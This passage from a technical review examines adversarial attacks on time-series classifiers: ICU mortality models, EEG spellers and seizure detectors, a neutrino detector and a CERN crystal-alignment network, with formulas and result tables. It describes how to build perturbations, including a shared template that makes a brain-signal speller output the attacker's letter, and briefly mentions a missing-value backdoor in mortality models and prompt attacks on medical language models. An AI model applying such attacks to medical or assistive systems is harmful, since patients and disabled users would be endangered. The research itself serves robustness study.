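An experiment with brain scans showed the opposite error, with large gradients where the data had no useful information for the classifier. Volunteers performed a task in the scanner and then rested, and the classifier had to identify the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. But for an LSTM trained on both periods, more than 70% of the tenth of cells with the largest gradients fell in the rest period. Removing those cells lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, whereas removing the top tenth chosen by the attention network lowered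 it by 6%.

These maps show gradients rather than perturbations, but the attack on the mortality model follows the same kind of gradient. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) describes a training method that removed an LSTM's bias towards late steps on similar synthetic data. One could check how much the fading matters by repeating Sun and colleagues' attack on a mortality model trained this way and seeing whether the recent hours still stand out.

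### TSFool's objection to gradient attacks

Wang, Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *TSFool* that a recurrent network's loop "prevents direct model differentiation", so gradient attacks cannot perform well on it. If that were right, the maps of the mortality model would be of very little use.

They cite *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which raises and solves the problem of computing derivatives through a recurrent network's loop. Writing out one copy of the network for each time step turns the loop into a chain, so the chain rule applies. Standard LSTM training computes derivatives the same way. Papernot and colleagues used these derivatives to attack an LSTM that classifies film reviews. On its training reviews, they made every prediction wrong by changing about nine words out of 71.

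Wang and colleagues know of this unfolding but consider it too slow for long series. Their own comparison, on recurrent classifiers for ten UCR datasets, suggests otherwise:

| Attack | Success rate | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.1% | 0.002 |
| PGD | 76.8% | 0.133 |
| DeepFool | 81.6% | 0.028 |
| JSMA | 83.5% | 1.029 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 69.9% | 3.202 |
| TSFool | 87.8% | 0.023 |

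Gradient attacks work on these recurrent networks, and the quickest is more than ten times faster than TSFool. The computation needed to unfold the network is not a concern for an intensive-care record of 48 steps. The gradients may be small for early steps, but this affects where the perturbations fall much more than whether the attack succeeds.

TSFool is a different kind of attack that looks for a series the network misclassifies even though it resembles the rest of its true class. To find one, it builds a simplified copy of the network, a finite automaton that moves between a limited number of states, and picks series that the automaton classifies correctly and the network does not. It then takes the nearest correctly classified series from the same class, moves it towards the misclassified one until it is just short of the network's decision boundary, and adds a little noise to push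 it across.

Wang and colleagues judge the result by a camouflage coefficient:

$$C = \frac{\|x_{\text{adv}} - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x_{\text{adv}} - m_j\| / d_j}$$

Here m is the centre of a class, d is the average distance of its members from that centre, and i and j denote the original and predicted classes. A value below 1 means that the attacked series is still closer to its original class than to the predicted one, allowing for the size of each class. TSFool averaged 0.81 and FGSM 1.08.

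TSFool moves one real series towards another, so there is no reason to expect its perturbation to fade at early steps. A map of that perturbation would largely show how the two series differ, which reflects the data more than the network's sensitivity.

### Blank cells at the start of the record

Padding is a third possible cause of the recency pattern, unrelated to medicine or LSTMs. The median record has 32 observations, so at least half of the records have no data in the first 16 columns, which Sun and colleagues filled with a masking value. If the LSTM skips masked steps, as is usual, their derivatives are zero and a gradient attack cannot change them.

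The susceptibility score divides by the number of patients in the whole dataset, including those with no data in the cell. Suppose the attack has no preference for any hour and changes sodium in 80% of the patients who have a reading there. The share of all patients changed is then 80% in the last column, where everyone has data, and 32% in a column where only 40% have data. If the largest change is the same in both, the last column scores 2.5 times as high only because of padding. Dividing by the number of patients with data in the cell would fix this.

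Sun and colleagues do not say whether they excluded padded cells from the attack or from the scores. If the attack could alter padded cells, some marks on the maps would represent errors in measurements that nobody took.

The masking value may also have distorted the scale. The paper describes the rescaling after the padding, with the minimum and maximum taken over all time steps. If sodium ranged from 125 to 150 and the masking value were 0, the range would be 150 instead of 25, and a change of 0.15 on the rescaled values would mean 22.5 units instead of 3.75. All the real sodium values would then sit in a narrow band near the top of the scale, and the network could use them only by being very sensitive to small differences. That might help explain why sodium ranks first and second. But blood pH varies even less in proportion to its level and ranks only 12th and 5th, so this is at best a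 partial explanation.

Padding can explain why the first day looks empty, but probably not why the last few hours stand out from the hours just before them, because it affects neighbouring late columns almost equally unless many records are very short. The early peaks for breathing rate, oxygen saturation and sodium may be the most informative marks on the maps, because padding and fading gradients would both tend to weaken early peaks.

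Rebuilding the maps from only the patients with all 48 steps would remove the effect of padding. To test how much the classifier relies on early and late measurements, one could replace the first 24 hours of each record with another patient's and measure how far the AUC falls, then do the same with the last 24. Sun and colleagues report neither experiment.

### Could the scores decide how often to test patients?

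The evidence does not support Sun and colleagues' suggestion that a clinician could make a first prediction at admission and then use each laboratory test's susceptibility score to decide how often to repeat it. They suggest this because laboratory tests are expensive.

One obstacle is that a cell often holds a filled-in value rather than a test result. Suppose a patient has two sodium readings in 48 hours, 138 and 142, and the other 46 hourly cells hold their average, 140. If an error raises the second reading by 4, its cell rises by 4 and each of the 46 filled cells rises by 2. The attack doesn't reproduce this effect because it treats the cells as independent and changes only a few of them.

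The right interval between tests also depends on how quickly a quantity changes and what doctors would do about a new result, and the susceptibility score includes neither. Glucose can change a great deal within an hour, while creatinine usually changes much more slowly. Even if a model were equally sensitive to both, repeating the creatinine test every hour would add almost nothing.

Running a test less often because its score is low would be the more dangerous mistake. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested mortality models trained on MIMIC-III and on another intensive-care database. They started from the records of healthy-looking survivors and moved vital signs into dangerous ranges, mostly by direct editing and in 12 cases by following the model's gradient. The gradient method is technically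 an adversarial attack, but the expected result is reversed. The altered record describes a sicker patient, so the model fails if its prediction stays the same.

The models often missed critical cases. An LSTM detected only 37.8% of cases with one critically abnormal vital sign, and it hardly responded to low blood oxygen or abnormal glucose. Across the tests based on a standard scale of consciousness, the models missed 66% of the injuries.

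An attack on such a model would probably not change blood oxygen, so it would appear safe on the map. In Sun and colleagues' rankings, oxygen saturation comes 13th and 12th. The LSTMs are different, so this doesn't prove that theirs had the same blind spot, but a low score could mean either that a measurement is harmless or that the model wrongly ignores it. Potassium, which can stop the heart at extreme levels, ranks 10th and 14th.

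According to Hannah Nelson of TechTarget, the researchers warn that training a medical model to resist small changes, as ordinary robustness work does, may make it even less responsive to real changes in a patient.

### Later attacks on health records

*Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) attacks models of MIMIC-III records with a method that exploits the records' structure over time. It then searches the perturbations for susceptible patterns and proposes these as decision support for monitoring patients. The objections to using susceptibility scores this way also apply to patterns, unless someone shows that the patterns are medically important and don't just affect the model's predictions.

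Most later work tried to make the attacks stronger or more realistic. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) used gradients and the target model's attention weights to choose a few entries to alter, while keeping the chance of detection low. The attack reduced the model's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. *MedAttacker* (2021) and *SurvAttack* (2024) are black-box attacks. *SurvAttack* targets models of patient survival and takes into account how clinically similar the altered record is to the original.

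*RADAR* (Wang et al., 2020) proposed a detector for attacked records based on a recurrent autoencoder, a network that compresses a sequence and reconstructs it. *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models Using Electronic Health Records* (Razmi et al., 2023) examined attacks on the explanations of a model's predictions, which are another reason for caution about any map.

Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, planted a backdoor in mortality models for MIMIC-III, using the pattern of missing values as the hidden trigger. A model can learn from the positions of empty cells, and a map limited to changes in recorded values would not show this weakness.

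Realistic limits on the size of a perturbation are still hard to set. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) rescales every answer and test result to between −1 and 1, and counts perturbations of 1.5 to 2.0 as large but medically plausible. However, a limit of 2.0 allows any value to be changed to any other, even the lowest to the highest. Some recent work has moved from measurements to text. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, for example, used 1,200 patient notes from MIMIC-III to test whether altered prompts or training could make language models give harmful advice.

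*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (August 2026) also measures sensitivity but draws the opposite conclusion from it. The paper audits models that recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The audit adds random noise to creatinine at every time step, leaves blood pressure and related signs unchanged, and measures how much the recommendation changes. It counts any change as a fault, on the grounds that creatinine should not drive decisions about circulation. This premise is debatable, since creatinine is part of the standard score for organ failure in sepsis.

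Sun and colleagues treated sensitivity to creatinine as a reason to measure creatinine more carefully, whereas in the audit, such sensitivity counts as a sign that the model has learned a spurious correlation. The measured sensitivity could be the same in both cases, so choosing between these interpretations requires medical evidence about how creatinine should affect the decision, which an attack on the model cannot provide.

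## Brain signals and one perturbation shared by many recordings

The maps of intensive-care records combined perturbations computed separately for each patient. Researchers who attack brain recordings have also computed single perturbations that work on many recordings at once, which gives some idea of what the classifier responds to across those recordings.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity as voltages at electrodes on the scalp, with one channel per electrode. In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (brain-computer interfaces), Zhang and Wu (2019) made the first gradient attacks on convolutional EEG classifiers, using a new perturbation for each recording. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) then used fixed perturbations against spellers, systems that let people type with brain signals.

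### How a speller infers a letter

A P300 is a rise in voltage that typically appears 250 to 500 milliseconds after a rare event that a person is watching for. The speller shows 36 characters in a six-by-six grid and flashes the rows and columns one at a time in random order. The user stares at one character, so only flashes of its row and column should produce a P300.

A classifier takes the 600 milliseconds of EEG recorded after each flash and estimates the probability that the recording contains a P300. Recordings that contain one are called targets. The speller outputs the character where the most likely row and column cross. Single recordings are noisy, so the speller flashes all 12 rows and columns up to 15 times and combines the results by voting. At 175 milliseconds per flash, including the pause, 15 rounds take 31.5 seconds.

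An attacker only has to make the flashes of another row and column look more like targets, and can leave the real P300s intact.

### Building the template

The attack starts from the non-target recordings in one person's training data. With 85 characters, 15 rounds and 10 non-target flashes per round, there are 12,750 of them. For each recording X, Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss for the label "target", divide it by its L2 norm, and add up the results:

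$$\tilde P = -\sum_{X} \frac{\nabla_X J(X, \text{target})}{\|\nabla_X J(X, \text{target})\|_2}$$

The published formula has no minus sign. Without one, the template would make the classifier less likely to detect a P300, so the omission is probably a mistake in the write-up.

A filter then keeps the frequencies from 0.1 to 15 Hz. The attack keeps only the first 350 milliseconds and rescales each channel to an L2 norm of 0.5. At 240 measurements per second, the template has 84 time steps, so a typical change is 0.5/√84, or about 0.055 standard deviations, since the channels are z-normalised. The attacker adds the template whenever the chosen row or column flashes.

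For a linear classifier, summing the normalized gradients gives the best direction for an L2 budget. If the score is w · x + b, the gradient of this loss at every recording is −w times a positive number. Dividing each gradient by its norm removes that number, so all 12,750 gradients become identical and the template points along w.

If the decision boundary is slightly curved, each gradient has a shared part and a part specific to the recording. When the gradients are added together, the sum of the shared parts grows in proportion to the number of recordings. The specific parts are unrelated to each other, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number, as random noise does. If every gradient has length 1 and its shared part has length 0.3, the shared parts of 12,750 recordings add up to a length of 3,825 and the specific parts to only about 108.

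The attacked classifier combines the channels with spatial filters, computes covariances, takes a matrix logarithm and applies logistic regression, so it is not linear. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the attack worked so well. One possible reason is that some of the covariances are between the recording and fixed average responses from the training data, and those covariances are linear in the recording before the logarithm.

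### Accuracy before and after

The main test used two people, with 100 characters each. The table shows how often the speller output the character the user wanted and, in the last column, how often it output the character the attacker wanted, averaged over all 36 possible choices.

| Subject, rounds | User's letter, clean | User's letter, random noise | User's letter, attack | Attacker's letter, attack |
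|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5 | 64% | 65% | 7.2% | 82.5% |
| A, 15 | 91% | 92% | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| B, 5 | 79% | 79% | 10.7% | 71.3% |
| B, 15 | 93% | 91% | 4.9% | 90.7% |

Even a perfect attack would produce the letter the user wanted 2.8% of the time, because the attacker's letter would match it in one case out of 36.

The random noise went through the same filter, time window and scaling as the template but did almost no damage. The template's damage must therefore come from its shape.

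These rates apply to letters rather than single recordings. The speller picks each letter by vote, so a template that makes most of the chosen flashes look like targets can succeed even if it fails on many of them. This probably explains why the attack worked better with more rounds.

Zhang and colleagues also tested eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that can take away speech and movement. The speller's accuracy fell from 79% to 3% for one patient, but only from 100% to 98% for another. A template made for one patient had almost no effect on another patient's classifier. Templates partly transferred to a second type of classifier for the same patient, although in one case the attacker's success rate fell from 96% to 53%.

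### Does the template resemble a P300?

Zhang and colleagues don't say what the template looks like. They report that the attacked recordings look the same as the originals, and that the average target and non-target responses barely change. But the template coincides with only about a fifth of the non-target flashes, so it would change their average by about 0.01 standard deviations, which is too little to see in a plot whatever the template's shape.

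The template probably resembles a P300 somewhat, because the classifier compares each recording with average responses. But the template ends at 350 milliseconds, so it could contain only the early part of a typical P300. The lack of transfer between patients is weak evidence against a generic P300 shape, though it could also arise because each patient's classifier has its own spatial filters.

A direct test would be to subtract the average non-target response from the average target response, process the difference the same way as the template, and add it to the recordings in place of the template. If this worked about as well, the attack would amount to adding a tiny P300.

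Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on another type of speller, in which 40 characters flicker at different frequencies and the brain signal follows the frequency of the character the user watches. Here they do report a resemblance, as the template for the 13 Hz character stays in step with a 13 Hz wave. This is expected, because the attack maximises the signal's match with such a wave.

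Adding a plain wave of similar energy at one of the 40 frequencies lowered accuracy from 80–90% to 48–84%. The optimised templates lowered it to 26% or less for six of the eight subjects. Imitating the signal accounts for some of the drop in accuracy, but the details of the template also matter. The templates usually worked on other people too, perhaps because each character flickers at the same frequency for everyone.

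### What the sum reveals and hides

Zhang and colleagues tested the template on recordings they had not used to make it, so it could not exploit the noise in those recordings, as a perturbation made for a single recording can. Its success shows that shifting many non-target recordings in the same direction makes the classifier more likely to label them as targets.

The P300 template's effect also depends on its timing. When the researchers delayed it relative to the flash, it quickly became no more effective than random noise. The classifier is therefore sensitive to a pattern at particular times after the flash. A perturbation computed for a single recording could fall at those times by chance.

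Summing the gradients hides how they vary between recordings. Suppose the gradients of two recordings are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their sum is (1.6, 0), which is zero at the second time step even though both outputs are sensitive there. The length of the sum divided by the number of recordings would measure how well the gradients agree. It is 1 if they are all identical and about 0.01 if 12,750 of them are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues don't report this value, and the later rescaling removes that information from the template.

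The processing also keeps the pattern from extending past 350 milliseconds, although the classifier's input covers 600. The filter suppresses oscillations above 15 Hz. Because the processing gives every channel the same L2 norm, the template can't show which electrodes the classifier is most sensitive to.

### Universal perturbations for three networks

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, looked for shared perturbations without fixing a band or time window in advance. They define a universal perturbation v by two conditions:

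$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[k(x_i+v) \ne k(x_i)\big] \ge s, \qquad \|v\|_p \le \xi$$

Here k(x) is the predicted label, s the success rate the attacker wants, and ξ the size limit. One of their methods goes through the recordings in turn. Whenever v fails to change a label, the method adds the smallest further change that DeepFool can find, then brings v back within the limit. The other method, total loss minimisation, runs gradient descent on v to worsen the classifier's predictions as much as possible across the whole training set, and it usually worked better.

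With a limit of ξ = 0.2 under the L∞ norm, this method lowered the accuracy of EEGNet, a small convolutional network, from 81% to 17% on a P300 dataset. Noise with the same limit left accuracy at 80%. The average accuracy over the two classes under attack was 50%, and about one recording in six in this dataset is a target, so the network must have been labelling nearly everything a target.

A shared perturbation can hardly do worse than that to a nearly linear two-class classifier. It shifts every score by about the same amount, so it can push all the recordings into one class but can't swap the classes. Perturbations computed separately for each recording can swap them, as BIM's did on the Ham dataset.

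The patterns differed between networks trained on the same P300 data. At one electrode, the perturbation for EEGNet had most of its energy between 3 and 8 Hz and from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. The perturbation for a deeper network was mainly between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds, and the one for a shallower network was mostly at high frequencies. Cutting these perturbations off at 0.35 seconds would have removed nearly everything that stood out in the deeper network's pattern.

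Different shared perturbations can be about equally effective against the same network. An L1 penalty made the perturbation sparse and an L2 penalty made it smaller, but average accuracy on the P300 data stayed between 17% and 18% with either penalty or with none.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding the same waveform to every electrode's signal, which reduced accuracy less. On a task in which people imagined moving different parts of the body, the shallow network's accuracy stayed at 74%. The network may rely on differences between electrodes, which a shared waveform would leave unchanged.

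### Changing the power of brain rhythms

In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked seizure detectors, which have no flash to align recordings to. These classifiers receive maps of rhythm power over the scalp. The researchers used five-second EEG segments from children with epilepsy, half of them recorded during seizures. For each second and each of 22 electrodes, they computed the average strength of four rhythms: delta (0.5–4 Hz), theta (4–8 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz) and beta (13–30 Hz). They then interpolated between electrodes to make one map per rhythm per second.

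The dense attack applies FGSM to the maps, finds the change at each electrode, adjusts the rhythm's strength there, and converts the result back into voltages. Unlike the P300 attack, which reuses one template, it computes a new perturbation for every recording.

The map values go up to 50. With ε = 0.5, the accuracy of two purely convolutional classifiers fell from 92% to 12% and 9%, and that of two classifiers with recurrent layers fell from 93% and 94% to 53%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 left all four with accuracies between 79% and 84%.

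The perturbations depended heavily on this representation of the signal, and they succeeded at most 3% of the time against networks that received the raw EEG. Yu and colleagues suggest that those networks use detail within each second, which averaging the power discards.

The sparse version uses differential evolution, a search that mutates and recombines candidate perturbations. It needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients. When allowed to change at most five of the 110 combinations of electrode and second, it succeeded on 30% of recordings, compared with about 36% for FGSM on the same classifier.

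A stronger form of the attack reached 80%, but it is no longer confined to a few electrodes. The search may propose changes larger than ε, and the attack spreads the excess equally over all the electrodes, using the signs from the dense gradient attack. A map of that perturbation would therefore be misleading about how many electrodes the search picked.

### Seizure detectors in 2026

Newer seizure detectors are also easy to fool. Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, attacked four of them with FGSM, limiting the change in each channel to between 1% and 10% of that channel's standard deviation. The table gives results on recordings from Temple University Hospital. The F1 score combines the share of seizures found with the share of alarms that were correct.

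| Detector | Clean F1 | Change under white noise | Lowest F1 under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| EEGNet | 0.57 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| EEGWaveNet | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| EventNet | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.28 |

The white noise had a tenth of the signal's amplitude, about the same as the largest FGSM perturbation, so the direction of the perturbation again mattered far more than its size.

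EEGWaveNet's performance fell the least, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Its performance was lower to begin with, and FGSM is a weak attack. Its final decision is also a majority vote among five networks, which has no useful gradient.

The same caution applies to *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026), which reports that a small custom network withstood FGSM better than three established EEG networks. According to *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), little work has examined the adversarial robustness of EEG foundation models, which are trained on large collections of recordings and then adapted to a task.

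### Do the electrodes match known sources?

We can't tell from the epilepsy attack whether the sparse search tends to choose electrodes near the seizure's origin, because Yu and colleagues don't report which electrodes it chose or where each child's seizures began. The search also starts at random and stops at the first success, so a different run might choose other electrodes. A fair test would be to repeat the search many times for each patient and check whether it chose electrodes near the origin more often than chance.

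Experiments that disable electrodes come closer to testing which electrodes a detector relies on. Mohammadi and Zarei set two electrodes at a time to zero. Focal seizures often begin in the temporal lobes, but EEGNet's F1 score on the hospital data fell by only 0.06 without the temporal pair, compared with 0.13 without the pair at the back of the head. EventNet's score fell more without the temporal pair (0.08) than without the back pair (0.03). The seizures were the same for both detectors, so where they began can't alone explain which electrodes mattered.

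Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared electrodes near the expected source of a signal with control electrodes elsewhere. In every foundation model they analysed, strong noise did more damage on average near the expected source than at the control electrodes. Maps of how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction often highlighted the expected regions in movement tasks, but for seizures they were diffuse in all but one model.

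On two movement datasets, most models lost more accuracy without the control electrodes than without the electrodes expected to matter. Širca and colleagues attribute this to eye movements that contaminated the recordings. A model can therefore rely on electrodes far from the brain activity it is supposed to detect.

How an experiment removes electrodes also affects the result. One model, BrainOmni, lost 12.0 percentage points when the researchers replaced the task-related channels with zeros, but only 3.8 when they left those channels out of the input. Much of the larger drop therefore came from the unfamiliar zeros, not from the loss of those channels' signals.

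## A classifier at the Large Hadron Collider and the effect of preprocessing

Adversarial attacks can produce inputs that a classifier would not receive in normal use, like the zeros that exaggerated BrainOmni's reliance on some channels. Fink and colleagues measured how much such inputs distort an estimate of robustness, using a small convolutional network that helps align crystals in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at CERN.

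### Finding the right angle for a crystal

Some particles stray from the LHC's beam and form a halo around it. They can damage equipment or heat a magnet until it stops superconducting. Bent crystals a few millimetres long steer these particles into an absorber. A magnet would need a field of hundreds of tesla to bend them as sharply, according to Ricci, D'Andrea and colleagues (2024) in *Machine learning based crystal collimator alignment optimization*. The crystals steer particles by trapping them between their atomic planes, an effect physicists call channeling, which happens only within a narrow range of angles.

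To find that range, a motor slowly rotates the crystal while two detectors measure lost particles. When channeling begins, losses typically fall at the crystal and rise to a sharp peak at the absorber. The detectors take one reading per second, according to CERN's *Machine Learning model classifying crystal channeling in operation in CCC*, and their readings form a two-channel time series.

The network takes the latest stretch of this series, called a window, as input and gives probabilities for three classes: channeling, no channeling and "partial well", a shallower dip in losses that comes from the wrong set of planes. With each new reading, the window moves forward one step and the network classifies it again. An operator watches the curve of channeling probabilities to find the right region. A false alarm could end the search at a poor angle, and a missed detection means repeating the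 scan.

An early version of the network, with an average precision of 91%, detected channeling in operation with lead-ion beams. The version that Fink and colleagues attacked classified 278 of 296 test windows (93.9%) correctly. It cannot currently be used on a live beam because CERN switched off the LHC in June 2026 for an upgrade and plans to resume operation in 2030.

### Inputs that no signal can produce

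Before a window reaches the network, the software z-normalises each channel using that window's own mean and standard deviation. It then adds zeros at the start until the input is 630 steps long. The network has two convolutional layers, with 256 and 160 filters, followed by global average pooling and three logits.

Attack libraries normally perturb the array that enters the network, after all this preprocessing. A window with three readings shows the problem. The values (1, 2, 3) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so normalisation gives (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Suppose an attack adds 0.1 to the last value:

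$$(-1.22,\ 0,\ 1.32), \qquad \text{mean } 0.03, \quad \text{standard deviation } 1.04$$

Normalisation always produces a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no signal from the detectors could produce this input. Normalising it again gives (−1.21, −0.03, 1.24). The last value is now less than 0.02 above its original value, and the label may change back.

Fink and colleagues prove that impossible inputs like this exist arbitrarily close to any normalised window. The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish that these inputs distort the results much. Normalisation rules out only two kinds of change in each channel, shifting all the values by the same amount and stretching them by the same factor. In a window of 300 readings, that leaves 298 independent directions for the attack. The distortion could still be large if the network is especially sensitive to shifts and stretches, which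 is plausible because its training data contained neither.

Padding gives an attack more values to alter. If a window has 210 readings, the other 420 steps of the input are filled with zeros. Global average pooling gives every position the same weight, so the padding has twice the total weight of the readings. An attack that can alter the padding may change the label without altering any readings.

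*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes the same problem for any classifier that works on features computed from an object, not just time series classifiers. An attack can find a damaging change to the features, but there may be no straightforward way to construct an object with the changed features.

### Putting the preprocessing inside the attack

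Fink and colleagues' remedy is to perturb the raw signal and make the preprocessing part of the network. For reading t of channel c, the perturbed signal is

$$\hat x_{t,c} = x_{t,c} + \sigma_c(x)\,\big(\varepsilon^{\text{com}} u_t + \varepsilon^{\text{ind}} v_{t,c}\big), \qquad |u_t| \le 1,\ |v_{t,c}| \le 1$$

and the network receives

$$z_{t,c} = m_t\,\frac{\hat x_{t,c} - \mu_c(\hat x)}{\sigma_c(\hat x)}$$

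Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a channel, and m is 1 for readings and 0 for padding. Every operation has a derivative, so backpropagation can continue through the normalisation to u and v. A standard attack such as PGD then adjusts u and v within their limits of ±1. Any values within these limits give an input that some perturbed signal would produce.

The variable u represents fluctuations in the beam and has one value per time step, shared by both channels. The variable v represents noise in the electronics and has a separate value for each channel. In the main tests, the budget was 0.10 for u and 0.02 for v, in units of each channel's standard deviation. Fink and colleagues chose these values from recordings of ordinary noise, as cautious upper limits on plausible fluctuations.

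Each reading can therefore move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the two channels have to move nearly together. For example, u = 1 and v = (−1, 1) give changes of 0.08 and 0.12. If the channels move by equal amounts in opposite directions, each can change by at most 0.02, whereas an ordinary L∞ limit of 0.12 would allow +0.12 in one and −0.12 in the other. This restriction probably matters a great deal, since channeling itself moves the two signals in opposite directions.

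The noise model is still a simplification. It applies the same limit on errors at every time step, whereas a surge in the halo would probably change the losses roughly in proportion to their current level. It also replaces random electronic noise with the worst combination of errors within that limit, which random noise would almost never produce. The resulting robust accuracy therefore does not estimate how often the classifier fails in an ordinary scan. A test with random noise of the same size would have been informative, but Fink and colleagues do not report one.

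### Measurement uncertainty in a neutrino detector

Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, built an attack that can handle both levels and correlations. It has no fixed budget. It looks for the attacked input x′ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{x_i - x'_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 + f(x')^2$$

Here σᵢ is the measurement uncertainty of value i, and f is the network's score for the class it originally predicted. If the changes needed to flip the label are implausibly large compared with the uncertainties, the best solution does not flip it.

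For correlated inputs, the sum of squares becomes δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurement errors. Treating the LHC budgets of 0.10 and 0.02 as standard deviations gives each channel a variance of 0.0104 and the pair a covariance of 0.01. Raising both channels by 0.1 then gives a value of about 1, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 gives 50. The covariance form therefore penalizes opposite movements more heavily but still allows them.

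Flek and colleagues applied the attack to IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light from neutrinos. The network's input is the signal over time at each of 60 sensors on each of three cables. They set the uncertainty to 10% of each recorded value. They also left cells with no signal unchanged, which serves the same purpose as the padding mask at CERN.

IceCube had identified seven events as likely tau neutrinos. One lost that label at the 10% uncertainty. The other six kept it until the uncertainty was about ten times larger, a level the experiment rules out. In simulations, misclassified events changed label easily, unlike correctly classified ones, so the event that lost its label may have been misclassified. That fits the original analysis, which expected about half an event of background among the seven. However, the test treated all the cells as independent,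 and a more realistic covariance could change how easily each event changes label.

### Robust accuracy before and after checking

Fink and colleagues ran PGD with two attack libraries, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). They recorded the robust accuracy each library reported, then ran every successful example through the deployed pipeline and counted only those that stayed within the limits and still changed the prediction. They also ran attacks that ignored parts of the problem.

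| What the attack allows for | Library | Reported by the library | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, padding and noise model | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Normalisation, padding and noise model | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Padding and noise model | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Normalisation and noise model | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Normalisation and padding | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| None of the three | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

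The naive attack in the last row appeared to succeed on 268 of the 296 windows, but only 69 of its examples passed the check. Its reported robust accuracy of 0.095 is about 70 percentage points below the full method's 0.794. Allowing for preprocessing (normalisation and padding) closes 57 points of that gap, raising the figure to 0.669, and adding the noise model closes the other 12.5.

In the third row, the attack kept normalising with the mean and standard deviation of the original window. If it raises all three readings in the small example to (1.1, 2.1, 3.1), this normalisation gives (−1.10, 0.12, 1.35), so the classifier's input appears to change. The deployed software subtracts the new mean and gets (−1.22, 0, 1.22), the same values as before the attack.

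Ignoring the padding made the library's figure of 0.716 too low, because the attack could exploit steps that hold no readings. Checking the examples raised the figure to 0.919, which was too high because many of them failed the check and the attack had not looked for valid ones. The attack produced 24 valid examples, half as many as the full method found with the same library.

These results are also relevant to earlier attacks on z-normalised benchmark series, where a system that normalises each new series would undo part of the perturbation. The third row, where the check raised robust accuracy by only 9 points, is a better guide to the size of that effect than the 70-point gap. The effect could be larger or smaller for other networks, and it does not apply to *ECGadv*, which kept its attacked series normalised.

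The naive attack's checked result of 0.767 is oddly lower than the full method's 0.794, so the naive attack seems to have found eight more valid examples than an attack designed for the task. The likely reason is that the check covered the padding and each channel's total limit of 0.12, but not the requirement that the channels move together, so examples that moved them in opposite directions could pass. In that case, the two figures would describe different noise models, and the same applies to the 0.669.

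Even 0.794 is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as *RobustBench* (2020) notes for all attack-based figures. Such a bound can be loose. In the first two rows of the table, Foolbox changed the prediction for 61 windows and ART for 48 with the same PGD settings, so ART must have missed at least 13. The library's figure of 0.095 is not a bound at all, because it counts inputs that cannot occur.

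Fink and colleagues did not attempt a mathematical proof of a lower bound, because verification tools need special approximations for normalisation, which involves a variance, a square root and a division that all depend on the input.

Their definition of robust accuracy is also slightly lenient. It counts every window whose prediction stays the same under attack, even if that prediction was wrong, whereas the usual definition, as in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), counts only correct predictions. The network got 18 test windows wrong without an attack, so the share that stayed correct under attack is between 0.733 and 0.794.

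### Fine-tuning on attacked windows

To make the classifier more robust, Fink and colleagues fine-tuned the trained network on PGD examples, generating new ones as the network changed. They say this adversarial fine-tuning worked better than adversarial training from scratch, but give no figures for the comparison.

| Shared and separate budgets | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
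| No attack (accuracy) | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 |

The largest gain, 18.6 points, is at twice the budget that Fink and colleagues consider a cautious limit on real noise. At that limit, the gain is 6.8 points, so 20 more windows keep their label. The attack still succeeds on 41 windows, and Fink and colleagues conclude that fully automatic alignment remains difficult. They report results for the fine-tuned network only under PGD, the attack used in fine-tuning, so a different attack might succeed on more windows.

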